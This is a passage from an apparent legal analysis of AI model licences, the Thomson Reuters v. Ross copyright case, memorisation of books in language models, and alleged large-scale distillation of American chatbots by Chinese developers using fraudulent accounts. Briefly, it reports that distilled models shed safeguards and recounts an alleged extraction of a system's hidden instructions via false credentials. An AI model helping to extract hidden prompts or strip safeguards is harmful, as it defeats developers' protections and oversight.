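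These figures suggest that restrictions often get lost, but they don't measure breaches. OpenRAIL-M lets a distributor choose a different licence as long as the use restrictions remain, and a label on a website may not show whether they do. Many of the licences in the larger sample were also predicted. Some developers do keep track of the original terms. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence terms of their original base models.

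Enforcement is rarer still. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible-use terms by 2025, even though people had openly used image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. When the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites offering such images, the suit relied on California law, not on a developer's licence. Meta sent takedown requests in 2023 to people who had posted copies of its first Llama model, but eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

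Developers often can't tell when someone has broken the terms. Meta tells users that it has no access to the prompts they give a downloaded Llama model or to the model's answers. McDuff and colleagues, who support behavioural restrictions, describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". They suggest watermarks in outputs, methods of identifying a model's origin, and public channels for reporting violations.

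### Norms and refusals of service

A clause can influence people even if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may obey a doubtful term to avoid a long lawsuit it would probably win. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel obliged to keep unenforceable contracts. AI researchers often take developers' terms seriously, and some have described training on another company's outputs as stealing.

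Standard wording can help a norm spread. In March 2024, McDuff and colleagues put a licence generator online with ten mandatory restrictions and fifteen optional ones. People made 308 licences with it in 14 months. McDuff and colleagues also found similar restrictions, and sometimes nearly identical wording, across the major licences. A developer who wants to discourage fake medical advice or harassment can therefore use terms that many engineers already know.

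The clauses are also useful to companies that host models. A hosting company that has to include Gemma's restrictions in its own terms can cite them when it closes a customer's account, without first winning a copyright case. OpenAI enforced its terms this way in 2024, when it banned a developer who had used one of its hosted models to build a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Google reserves the right to restrict Gemma "remotely or otherwise", which could work on its own cloud service but not on a copy on somebody else's computer. A customer who loses an account can still download the weights and run the model privately.

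Henderson and Lemley worry that the people most likely to obey these terms pose the least danger. The Llama 3.2 use policy, for example, bans attempts to get around safety measures and makes no exception for researchers testing them in good faith. Someone who wants to make abusive images will probably ignore the policy. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit particular harmful uses, because such laws would apply whichever model a person used and wherever it came from.

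California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a contract term obliging licensees to preserve a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the contract term will achieve much if developers can't enforce it. But the duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. However, that duty applies only to licensees, so it doesn't cover a company like D, which trained its own model and has no licence.

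## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: is a trained model derived from what it learned from?

Copyright, unlike a licence, binds companies that never agreed to it, so a product's owner might use it against a stranger who trains a model on the product's contents. Thomson Reuters used copyright against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search engine on questions a contractor had written from the editorial notes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross lost on appeal in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

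### Training questions made from headnotes

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross. Their search engine would answer plain-English questions with passages from judicial opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, which anyone may copy, but it lacked examples of which passages answered which questions.

Westlaw had many such examples. It displays *headnotes*, short statements of the points of law in a case, above each opinion. Thomson Reuters' editors write the headnotes and link each one to the passage it came from. Judge Bibas (2025) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross asked to license Westlaw's content and that Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

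Ross then bought training data from LegalEase Solutions, which did have access to Westlaw. LegalEase supplied about 25,000 "Bulk Memos", each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The lawyers who wrote the memos turned thousands of headnotes into questions, under written instructions not to simply copy and paste. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2026), the passages they graded "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

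The court sealed the real memos, so Bibas made up an example from the definition of originality in *Feist*. In it, a headnote condenses the definition into one sentence, and the memo's question is whether originality means what the headnote says. Ross's model learned from thousands of such pairs to find the right passage for a new question, and customers saw only that passage.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year because of the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*), but kept defending the case.

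### What the courts protected

Thomson Reuters had no copyright in the opinions, and its editors' headnotes stay close to them. Under their guidelines, editors should generally follow the court's language and keep headnotes within 800 characters where possible. Ross argued that the headnotes were therefore not original enough for copyright protection.

In 2023, Bibas thought originality depended on how much a headnote's wording overlapped with the opinion's, and left the question to a jury. He reversed himself in February 2025, comparing an editor to a sculptor who makes something original by choosing which parts of a marble block to cut away. On this view, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose the words to quote. Ross replied, in a statement that Law360 quotes, that if nobody can own a sentence in an opinion, isolating that sentence should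 not make it protected.

The sculptor comparison matters less to the result than its critics suggest. Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes, but Bibas ruled on only 2,830 of them. Ross's own expert had found that the memo questions for these closely resembled the headnotes, and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas himself compared each headnote with its memo question and opinion. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes, subject to a trial on whether some of the copyrights had expired. He did not give Thomson Reuters judgment on any headnote that merely repeated the opinion.

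The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, agreed that the headnotes have the "creative spark" that *Feist* requires. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied *merger*, the doctrine that copyright does not protect an expression if there are very few ways to express its idea. An editor has little choice of words when a headnote must state a legal rule both briefly and accurately. The court in *Altai* filtered out program structures for a similar reason.

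### Why Ross's use was not fair

Bibas split the four fair use factors evenly. Ross won on the nature of the work, because headnotes involve only modest creativity, and on the amount used, because its product never displayed a headnote. Thomson Reuters won on the purpose of the use and the effect on the market, to which Bibas gave the most weight. Ross had used the headnotes to build a legal research tool that would compete with Westlaw. Ross had also affected a potential market for licensing headnotes as training data, even though Thomson Reuters had refused to sell it such a licence.

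Ross also relied on *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, Ross argued that it had only converted the headnotes into numerical data behind the scenes, much as Accolade had copied Sega's games only to study them. Bibas rejected the comparison because those cases involved computer code, and the copying had been necessary to reach functions or ideas that copyright does not protect. The ideas in a headnote are rules of law, which Ross could have read in the opinions themselves. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports that Thomson Reuters made much the same point on appeal.

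Ross's lawyer told the appeal judges in June 2026 that the ruling brought into question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (transcript filed in the Third Circuit, 2026). Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the use was not fair because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross therefore could not rely on the fair use defence that had protected Accolade and Connectix.

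The judges had also asked whether it mattered that Ross turned to LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross cited Supreme Court authority that being refused permission does not count against fair use. Thomson Reuters argued that bad faith was relevant in this case, if it ever is.

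Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### Distillation through a contractor

Ross's method would look a lot like distillation if Westlaw were a large language model. Suppose a developer refuses to let a competitor use its model. The competitor hires a contractor with an account to collect and reword the model's answers, then trains a student model on them. The competitor's customers never see the original answers. A contract claim might reach only the contractor, but a copyright claim could also reach the competitor, as it reached Ross. Thomson Reuters had also sued Ross for interfering with a contract, but it did not need that claim to win on copyright.

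On appeal, Ross did not contest that it was responsible for what LegalEase and its subcontractor had done, or that they had copied headnotes, so the ruling leaves a distiller free to contest both points. The distiller might say that it had ordered original training data and did not know where the contractor's answers came from. Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, but a court would still need a reason to hold the distiller responsible for the contractor's copies, or proof that the distiller made further copies itself.

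The more serious difference is that Thomson Reuters could show that its human editors had selected and worded the headnotes, whereas a language model produces its answers automatically. If nobody owns copyright in those answers, a competitor can copy all of them into its training data without infringing the developer's copyright, so it doesn't need to argue fair use.

Both courts also noted that Ross's product was not generative AI, by which Montgomery-Reeves meant that it returned passages from existing opinions and did not create new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test how far the reasoning extends. Madigan's (2026) article for the Copyright Alliance, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the position stated in its title.

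The fact that a student model is generative would help a distiller's fair use defense only to a limited extent. In 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, although one stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. A chatbot does something quite different from a novel, but a student model does the same job as its teacher, often for the same customers. Its maker would therefore look more like Ross than like a company that trains on novels when a court weighs purpose and market harm.

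### Is the model itself a copy?

Bibas compared the headnotes with the memo questions, not with Ross's finished model, so Ross could lose even if training had left no trace of any headnote in the model's weights. Whether a model is itself a copy of its training material is a separate question that affects everyone who handles the weights. If a model contains an infringing copy of a novel, a company that downloads the model also copies the novel, even if nobody ever prompts the model to produce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a court could order such a model destroyed, as courts have done with pirated DVDs.

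Some early plaintiffs in the United States argued that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that courts generally rejected this argument. This fits *Oracle v. Rimini*, which requires a derivative work to incorporate some of the earlier one. But a particular model may incorporate a particular work, and Lemley and Cooper write that no American court has yet addressed that question. Two European courts addressed it within a week of each other in November 2025.

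In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued in England over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country, since making the model would have infringed if Stability had done it there. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file of weights. But it held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and that these weights had never stored Getty's pictures. Getty received permission to appeal on this point.

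*GEMA v. OpenAI* reached the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, so the Munich Regional Court concluded that the model must contain them in some form. It held that storing them was a reproduction under copyright law, even though they existed only as numbers spread across the weights. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this storage. The ruling was open to appeal.

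The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. Getty did not argue that its photographs could be found in the weights, while GEMA could show that the model produced lyrics. A court could follow the reasoning in *Getty* and still find a copy if the evidence showed that a model had stored one. The harder disagreement is over whether information dispersed among billions of weights can count as storage.

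In a 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office took the view that a model can be a copy of works it learned from, because its weights are fixed in a tangible form and so is anything they contain. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case for this. They expect that under current law, American courts will most likely take a more practical approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, but this approach would not always favour them, because some works are very easy to extract.

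### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers say a model has *memorised* a text if the text can be reconstructed from the model. They usually test this by *extraction*, which means giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word.

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so one attempt might succeed or fail by luck. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of success. They took passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), used the first 50 as a prompt, and worked out the chance that the model would produce exactly the other 50. That chance is the product of 50 smaller ones:

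*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the chance of the correct first token after the prompt, *p*₂ is the chance of the correct second token if the first was right, and so on. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gives every correct token a 90 percent chance will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. For ordinary text that the model has not memorised, many correct tokens are much less likely than that, so the product is close to zero.

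Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent (one in a thousand) chance of reproducing it verbatim. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent. One early Llama model had about a 35 percent chance of reproducing a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user could expect the exact words about once in three attempts. To cover whole books, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which meant testing roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *Gatsby* alone.

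They applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

Showing that a model contains *Harry Potter* doesn't prove that it contains other authors' books, but it does contradict the claim that models learn only general patterns. Under the practical test that Lemley and Cooper expect, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of many other books. Passages near the 0.1 percent threshold are harder to classify. The threshold is conservative evidence of memorisation for scientific purposes, but a court might not care about a passage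 that takes a thousand attempts to obtain. But exact matching misses copies with a few words changed, which can also infringe.

### When a student model could be derivative

Suppose company A offers a chatbot and company C trains a student model on a million of its answers. A claims that the student model is a derivative work. Under American law, A has to show that copyright protects the answers, that A owns the copyright, and that C's model incorporates protected expression from the answers.

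A's first obstacle is establishing copyright in the answers, because *Thaler v. Perlmutter* requires a human author and the Copyright Office doesn't count prompting as authorship. British legislation from 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, though the work must still be original. A might do better there, but it would have to show that it made those arrangements even though C chose the questions.

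C could even have the better claim to ownership. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion because a user had chosen and refined the prompts and settings. The court treated the user, not the company that designed the model, as the author. Developers' terms often favor the customer too. OpenAI's terms, for example, have assigned to the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in an answer. A developer that does this can still sue a customer who breaks a promise about using the answers, but it has given away the copyright it would need to sue anyone else.

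If A does own some of the answers, it must also show that C's student model contains their expression. The obvious test is extraction, in which A would give the model the beginnings of its own chatbot's answers and measure how often the model completes them exactly. The model would probably fail to complete most of them, because models are more likely to memorise text they see many times, and an answer in a distillation set may appear only once. The student can learn to solve an equation or write in a certain tone from a million answers without being able to repeat any of them. Copyright does not protect methods, and a general tone is unlikely to count as protected expression.

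A's best chance of a copyright claim would be over text that its employees wrote. Developers often pay people to write example answers for training. If A's chatbot had memorised a long answer of this kind and repeated it often, C's model might memorise it too. The answer would have a human author and A would probably own the copyright, so A might then have a claim over that answer, though hardly over everything else that C's model can do.

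The expression that passes from a teacher model to a student model may also belong to a third party. If A's chatbot recites a chapter of *Harry Potter* and C's model learns it from those recitations, the novel's copyright owner may have a claim against both companies, but A has no claim. Under *Construx*, C can't defend itself by saying that it never used the book itself.

*Ross* gives A another possible claim. C copied the answers into its training data, as LegalEase copied headnotes into its memos, and A could sue over those copies even if the finished model contains none of their text. C would then have to rely on fair use, and that defense would be weaker because C was building a competitor. But A would still have to prove that it owned copyright in the answers, as Thomson Reuters did for its headnotes.

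## Distillation of American models by Chinese developers

Copyright gives a developer little power over a competitor that trains a model on answers from the developer's chatbot, because the developer may not own those answers. In 2026, American developers accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. They complained mainly of fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, and took their complaints to Congress rather than to a court.

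### Learning from probabilities or from text

Distillation trains a student model to give each possible next token about the same probability as a teacher model does. The training method depends on whether the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities or only its text.

Suppose a teacher model is completing the sentence "A high fever and a stiff neck suggest". It gives "meningitis" a probability of 80 percent, "influenza" 15 percent and "migraine" 5 percent. The student, partway through training, gives the same words 50, 30 and 20 percent. A developer who can see both sets of probabilities can calculate a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

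Loss = −Σ *t*(*w*) log *s*(*w*)

Here *t*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *s*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible word. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so training raises the student's probability for "meningitis" towards 80 percent and lowers its probability for "influenza" towards 15 percent. The student also learns that influenza is a more reasonable guess than migraine, which it could not learn from the teacher's top answer alone. Google researchers introduced this method in 2015.

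Companies that sell access to closed models usually return little more than text. The student's developer then has to treat each word the teacher wrote as the correct one:

Loss = −log *s*(*w\**)

Here *w\** is the word that the teacher chose. If the teacher wrote "meningitis", this loss pushes the student's probability for that word towards 100 percent. But if the developer could ask the same question many times, about 15 percent of the answers would be "influenza", and the average loss would equal the first loss. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text, but it needs more text because the signal is noisier. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice.

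A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

### What 10,750 examples taught a Qwen model

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) documents the process from start to finish. The team, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. They started with competition mathematics problems that had numerical answers and used a smaller OpenAI model to rewrite the existing solutions in more detail. They trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-72B on the rewritten solutions to get it used to long answers, then on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1.

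The student model solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. The one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, but the team had roughly matched o1-preview on this test within about ten weeks of OpenAI announcing that model.

A second experiment tested whether the training helped with other subjects. The researchers picked about 5,000 of the o1 mathematics answers in which the model reflected on its own work, had them translated into Chinese, and assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages. They trained a general-purpose Qwen model on these examples and tested it before and after.

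| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting sycophancy, in Chinese | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions, in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| General factual questions, in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three question sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |

The student model learned a way of working from the mathematics answers and applied it to questions unrelated to mathematics. The answers contained little factual knowledge, so it is unsurprising that the model gained none, and it lost some on one test.

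Alibaba had also done most of the student model's training before the team started. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) explains that a company can't steal an entire model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of developing its own. Helen Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

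### Do the teacher's safeguards carry over?

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Congress that safeguards are often lost.

The Shanghai results support this only weakly. Safety scores fell by just 1.3 points on average, although they fell from 92 to 86.5 on one of the three question sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because their examples contained no explicit safety training. But the experiment measured how much distillation weakened Qwen's own safeguards and did not measure how many of o1's safeguards were passed on to Qwen.

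The companies' claim is plausible for a simpler reason. A developer who wants a model that writes good code will collect the teacher model's answers about code, and has little use for examples of it refusing to help with a weapon. Some safeguards are also separate programs that check requests on the teacher's servers, and a student model can't learn those from the answers. The student's developer can add its own safeguards.

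### The accusations

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee on competition with China, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies, according to the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo.

Anthropic published a more detailed account on February 23, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 13 million came from MiniMax and only about 150,000, or roughly 1 percent, from DeepSeek. But the Shanghai team got its results with tens of thousands of examples, so a small number of well-chosen exchanges can still be valuable. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers.

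Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its strongest evidence of the exchanges' purpose comes from the MiniMax campaign, which it detected before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

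Anthropic published a description of this evidence but not the underlying records. Even complete records would show only what a company asked and what answers it received. To prove which model the company trained on those answers, Anthropic would need evidence from inside the company or from the finished model.

The American government then took up the accusations. On April 23, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a still larger campaign, Reuters reported. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese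 AI firms* lists the advisory's allegations by company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
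| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | No figure | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | No figure | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

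### China's reply

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, had already responded on July 27 to American threats of sanctions. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and reflected double standards, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that Chinese models came out very soon after the American ones they had supposedly copied, and were ahead in some abilities.

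In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, Toner's research centre, the ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that everybody distils. The two positions are compatible, but the second would matter more in a dispute over whether distillation is wrong. The ministry relied more heavily on that argument after the September advisory. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies around the world use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

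Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. Reuters reported in November that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

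### How much distillation explains

The American agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. They also said DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million excludes its spending on distilled data. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress.

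Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only factor in Chinese developers' progress, or even the primary one. She gives at least as much weight to other causes, including original Chinese research, hacking and insider theft. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues, on technical grounds, that answers from a leading model give a student model a fast start at reasoning, but that losing them would not greatly slow the Chinese companies. The newsletter Interconnected predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt smaller independent companies more than firms with large stores of data.

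According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly told researchers in 2023 not to distil competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. This is consistent with distillation helping a great deal but doesn't establish it, because ByteDance is only one company and differs from its rivals in many other ways.

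The commerce ministry's point about release dates is weaker than it looks. A company can't distil a model before it has access to it, but MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that the delay can be short. But some of the abilities in which Chinese models lead must have come from sources other than the American models they overtook.

If a developer sued, this disagreement would affect the damages. SAS had to estimate how many sales it lost because of World Programming's breach, and Anthropic would have to estimate how much worse a competing model would have been, or how much later it would have been released, without Claude's answers.

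### Breach of the terms of service

A developer's most obvious claim is breach of contract. According to Reuters, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

These terms restrict both access to the models and the use of their answers to train rivals. A Canadian company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a rival chatbot on the answers breaks only the rule on training. If a company in Beijing gives a false name and location to get an account but uses it only to translate letters, it breaks the access rules without training anything. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of breaking both kinds of rules.

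A company is bound by terms its employees accept on its behalf, usually even if they give a false name. If an independent reseller opened the account and sold the model's answers to the company, the model's developer would have to prove that the reseller was acting for the company, or that the company had induced the reseller to break its contract.

Researchers can also be unsure how far the terms reach. Huang and colleagues distilled o1 and published their results, but said in a footnote that, under OpenAI's terms, the distillation was strictly for research and they would not fully disclose it. Toner notes that developers largely accept academic distillation as long as nobody uses it to build a commercial competitor.

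### Does copyright law displace the ban on training?

A company sued for breaking the training clause would probably argue that copyright law preempts the claim, and *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) would support that argument. Bright Data collects public information from websites and sells it. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data because X's terms forbade collecting posts automatically. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint.

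Alsup held that copyright law preempted X's claims about copying and selling posts. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Yet X was trying to decide who could copy the posts and on what terms, which would have given it a private copyright system. Alsup treated the claims about access to X's computers separately, and they failed mainly because X had not plausibly alleged any harm to its servers. If X had alleged such harm, copyright law would not necessarily have blocked those claims.

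A distiller could argue that a developer's position is even weaker than X's, since many of a chatbot's answers may have no copyright owner. The developer would reply that Bright Data had collected public pages, whereas a chatbot's customer requests each answer under an agreement it has accepted. The rules on false accounts and regional access are much safer, because they concern who may use the developer's computers.

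Anthropic has been on the other side of this argument. Reddit, a discussion website, sued it in California in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's software had collected users' posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Like X, Reddit does not own its users' posts, and it made no copyright claim. Anthropic disputed the allegations and moved *Reddit v. Anthropic* to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims that federal law preempts.

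If courts accepted that argument broadly, they would weaken Anthropic's own ban on training competitors. Anthropic could still try to distinguish the two situations, because a visitor can read Reddit without an account, while nobody can use Claude without accepting its terms. But both companies want to use contracts to control training on text they may not own.

### Trade secrets collected one answer at a time

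Customers see a chatbot's answers, so a single answer is not much of a secret, but *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) suggests that a very large number of them might be treated differently. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance premiums and let the public look up individual quotes online. Its competitors hired a hacker, whose software collected more than 43 million quotes in four days.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, held that this could be theft of a trade secret even though anyone could see each quote. Compulife let people look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but that did not give them permission to use a robot to take a valuable part of the database. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the competitors had used improper means.

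On this reasoning, a company that uses thousands of false accounts to collect millions of answers could be accused of obtaining them by improper means, which include misrepresentation. But American trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, and a distiller would argue that it was only studying a product by using it, as World Programming did with SAS's software. That defence is less convincing if the distiller lied to get access.

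The developer would still have to identify a trade secret among the things taken. Compulife's quotes together reproduced a large part of its database, but a chatbot's answers don't reproduce its weights, however many a competitor collects. Toner suggests that the secret could be the developer's training data, which distillation might let a competitor recreate. The step-by-step reasoning that some developers hide from customers is perhaps a better candidate, because the developer takes measures to keep it confidential and it is useful for training.

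If a developer proved that a competitor had taken a trade secret, a court could also order the competitor to stop using data that contained the secret, and possibly a model trained on that data. A developer that won only its claim about the false accounts would struggle to get such an order.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows, and lets some victims sue. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database.

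The Canadian company with an honest account is in a similar position. It may have promised not to train a competing model, but it was allowed to use the chatbot, and training happens later on its own computers. A company that keeps using the service after a ban is easier to sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the law, but that Power Ventures had violated it by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

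Even a successful claim would concern only access. The plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion, and the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* associated the law with technological harms like damaged files. Sales lost to a student model would be hard to fit into that category.

### No developer has tested these claims

As of mid-November 2026, no developer was publicly known to have sued over distillation of its model. Toner described the breaches as contractual violations, and Reuters reported that distillation as such is not illegal. The closest American lawsuit may be a 2025 case in which the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using false credentials to extract the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's system. That dispute was about how Pathway allegedly got the information, not about training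 one model on another's answers.

The developers have not explained why they have not sued, but several reasons are likely. The defendants would be in China, and SAS had difficulty collecting even from a company in England. A lawsuit would let the defendants demand records of how the American company trained its own models. The court might also rule that copyright law preempts the ban on training, and an untested clause is more useful to developers than one a court has struck down. Meanwhile, they can close accounts and ask the government for help. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic wanted such help against Alibaba, but that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Just Security has published an argument for using other existing legal powers.

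### Developers who also learn from others

Many people found the American companies' complaints hypocritical, because they had trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors. Fortune's February coverage of Anthropic's accusations raised the question of where copying ends and ordinary industry practice begins (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic replies that distillation itself is a widely used and legitimate method. Developers distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, as Google does to make its Gemini Flash models, according to Toner. Anthropic objects to the Chinese companies' conduct because, it says, they used fraudulent accounts, ignored its terms, and acquired abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

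This answer works better for access than for training. Judge Alsup, one of the two California judges who held in 2025 that training on books was fair use, made a similar distinction in a suit authors brought against Anthropic. He did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Anthropic can consistently say that nobody should lie or steal to get training material, although the settlement makes it awkward for the company to say so.

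The developers' terms go further, because they also forbid an honest customer from training a competitor. A developer defending that rule must explain why training a student model on a teacher model's output should require permission if training Claude on a novel doesn't. The best available reason is that the student competes directly with the teacher. Direct competition also counted against Ross, but Ross had copied text that Thomson Reuters owned, and competition alone didn't stop Connectix from selling its PlayStation emulator.

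### Training on the student

Suppose Anthropic's allegations are correct and a Chinese company has distilled Claude into an open-weight model. An American company that has never had a Claude account then downloads that model and trains a third model on its answers.

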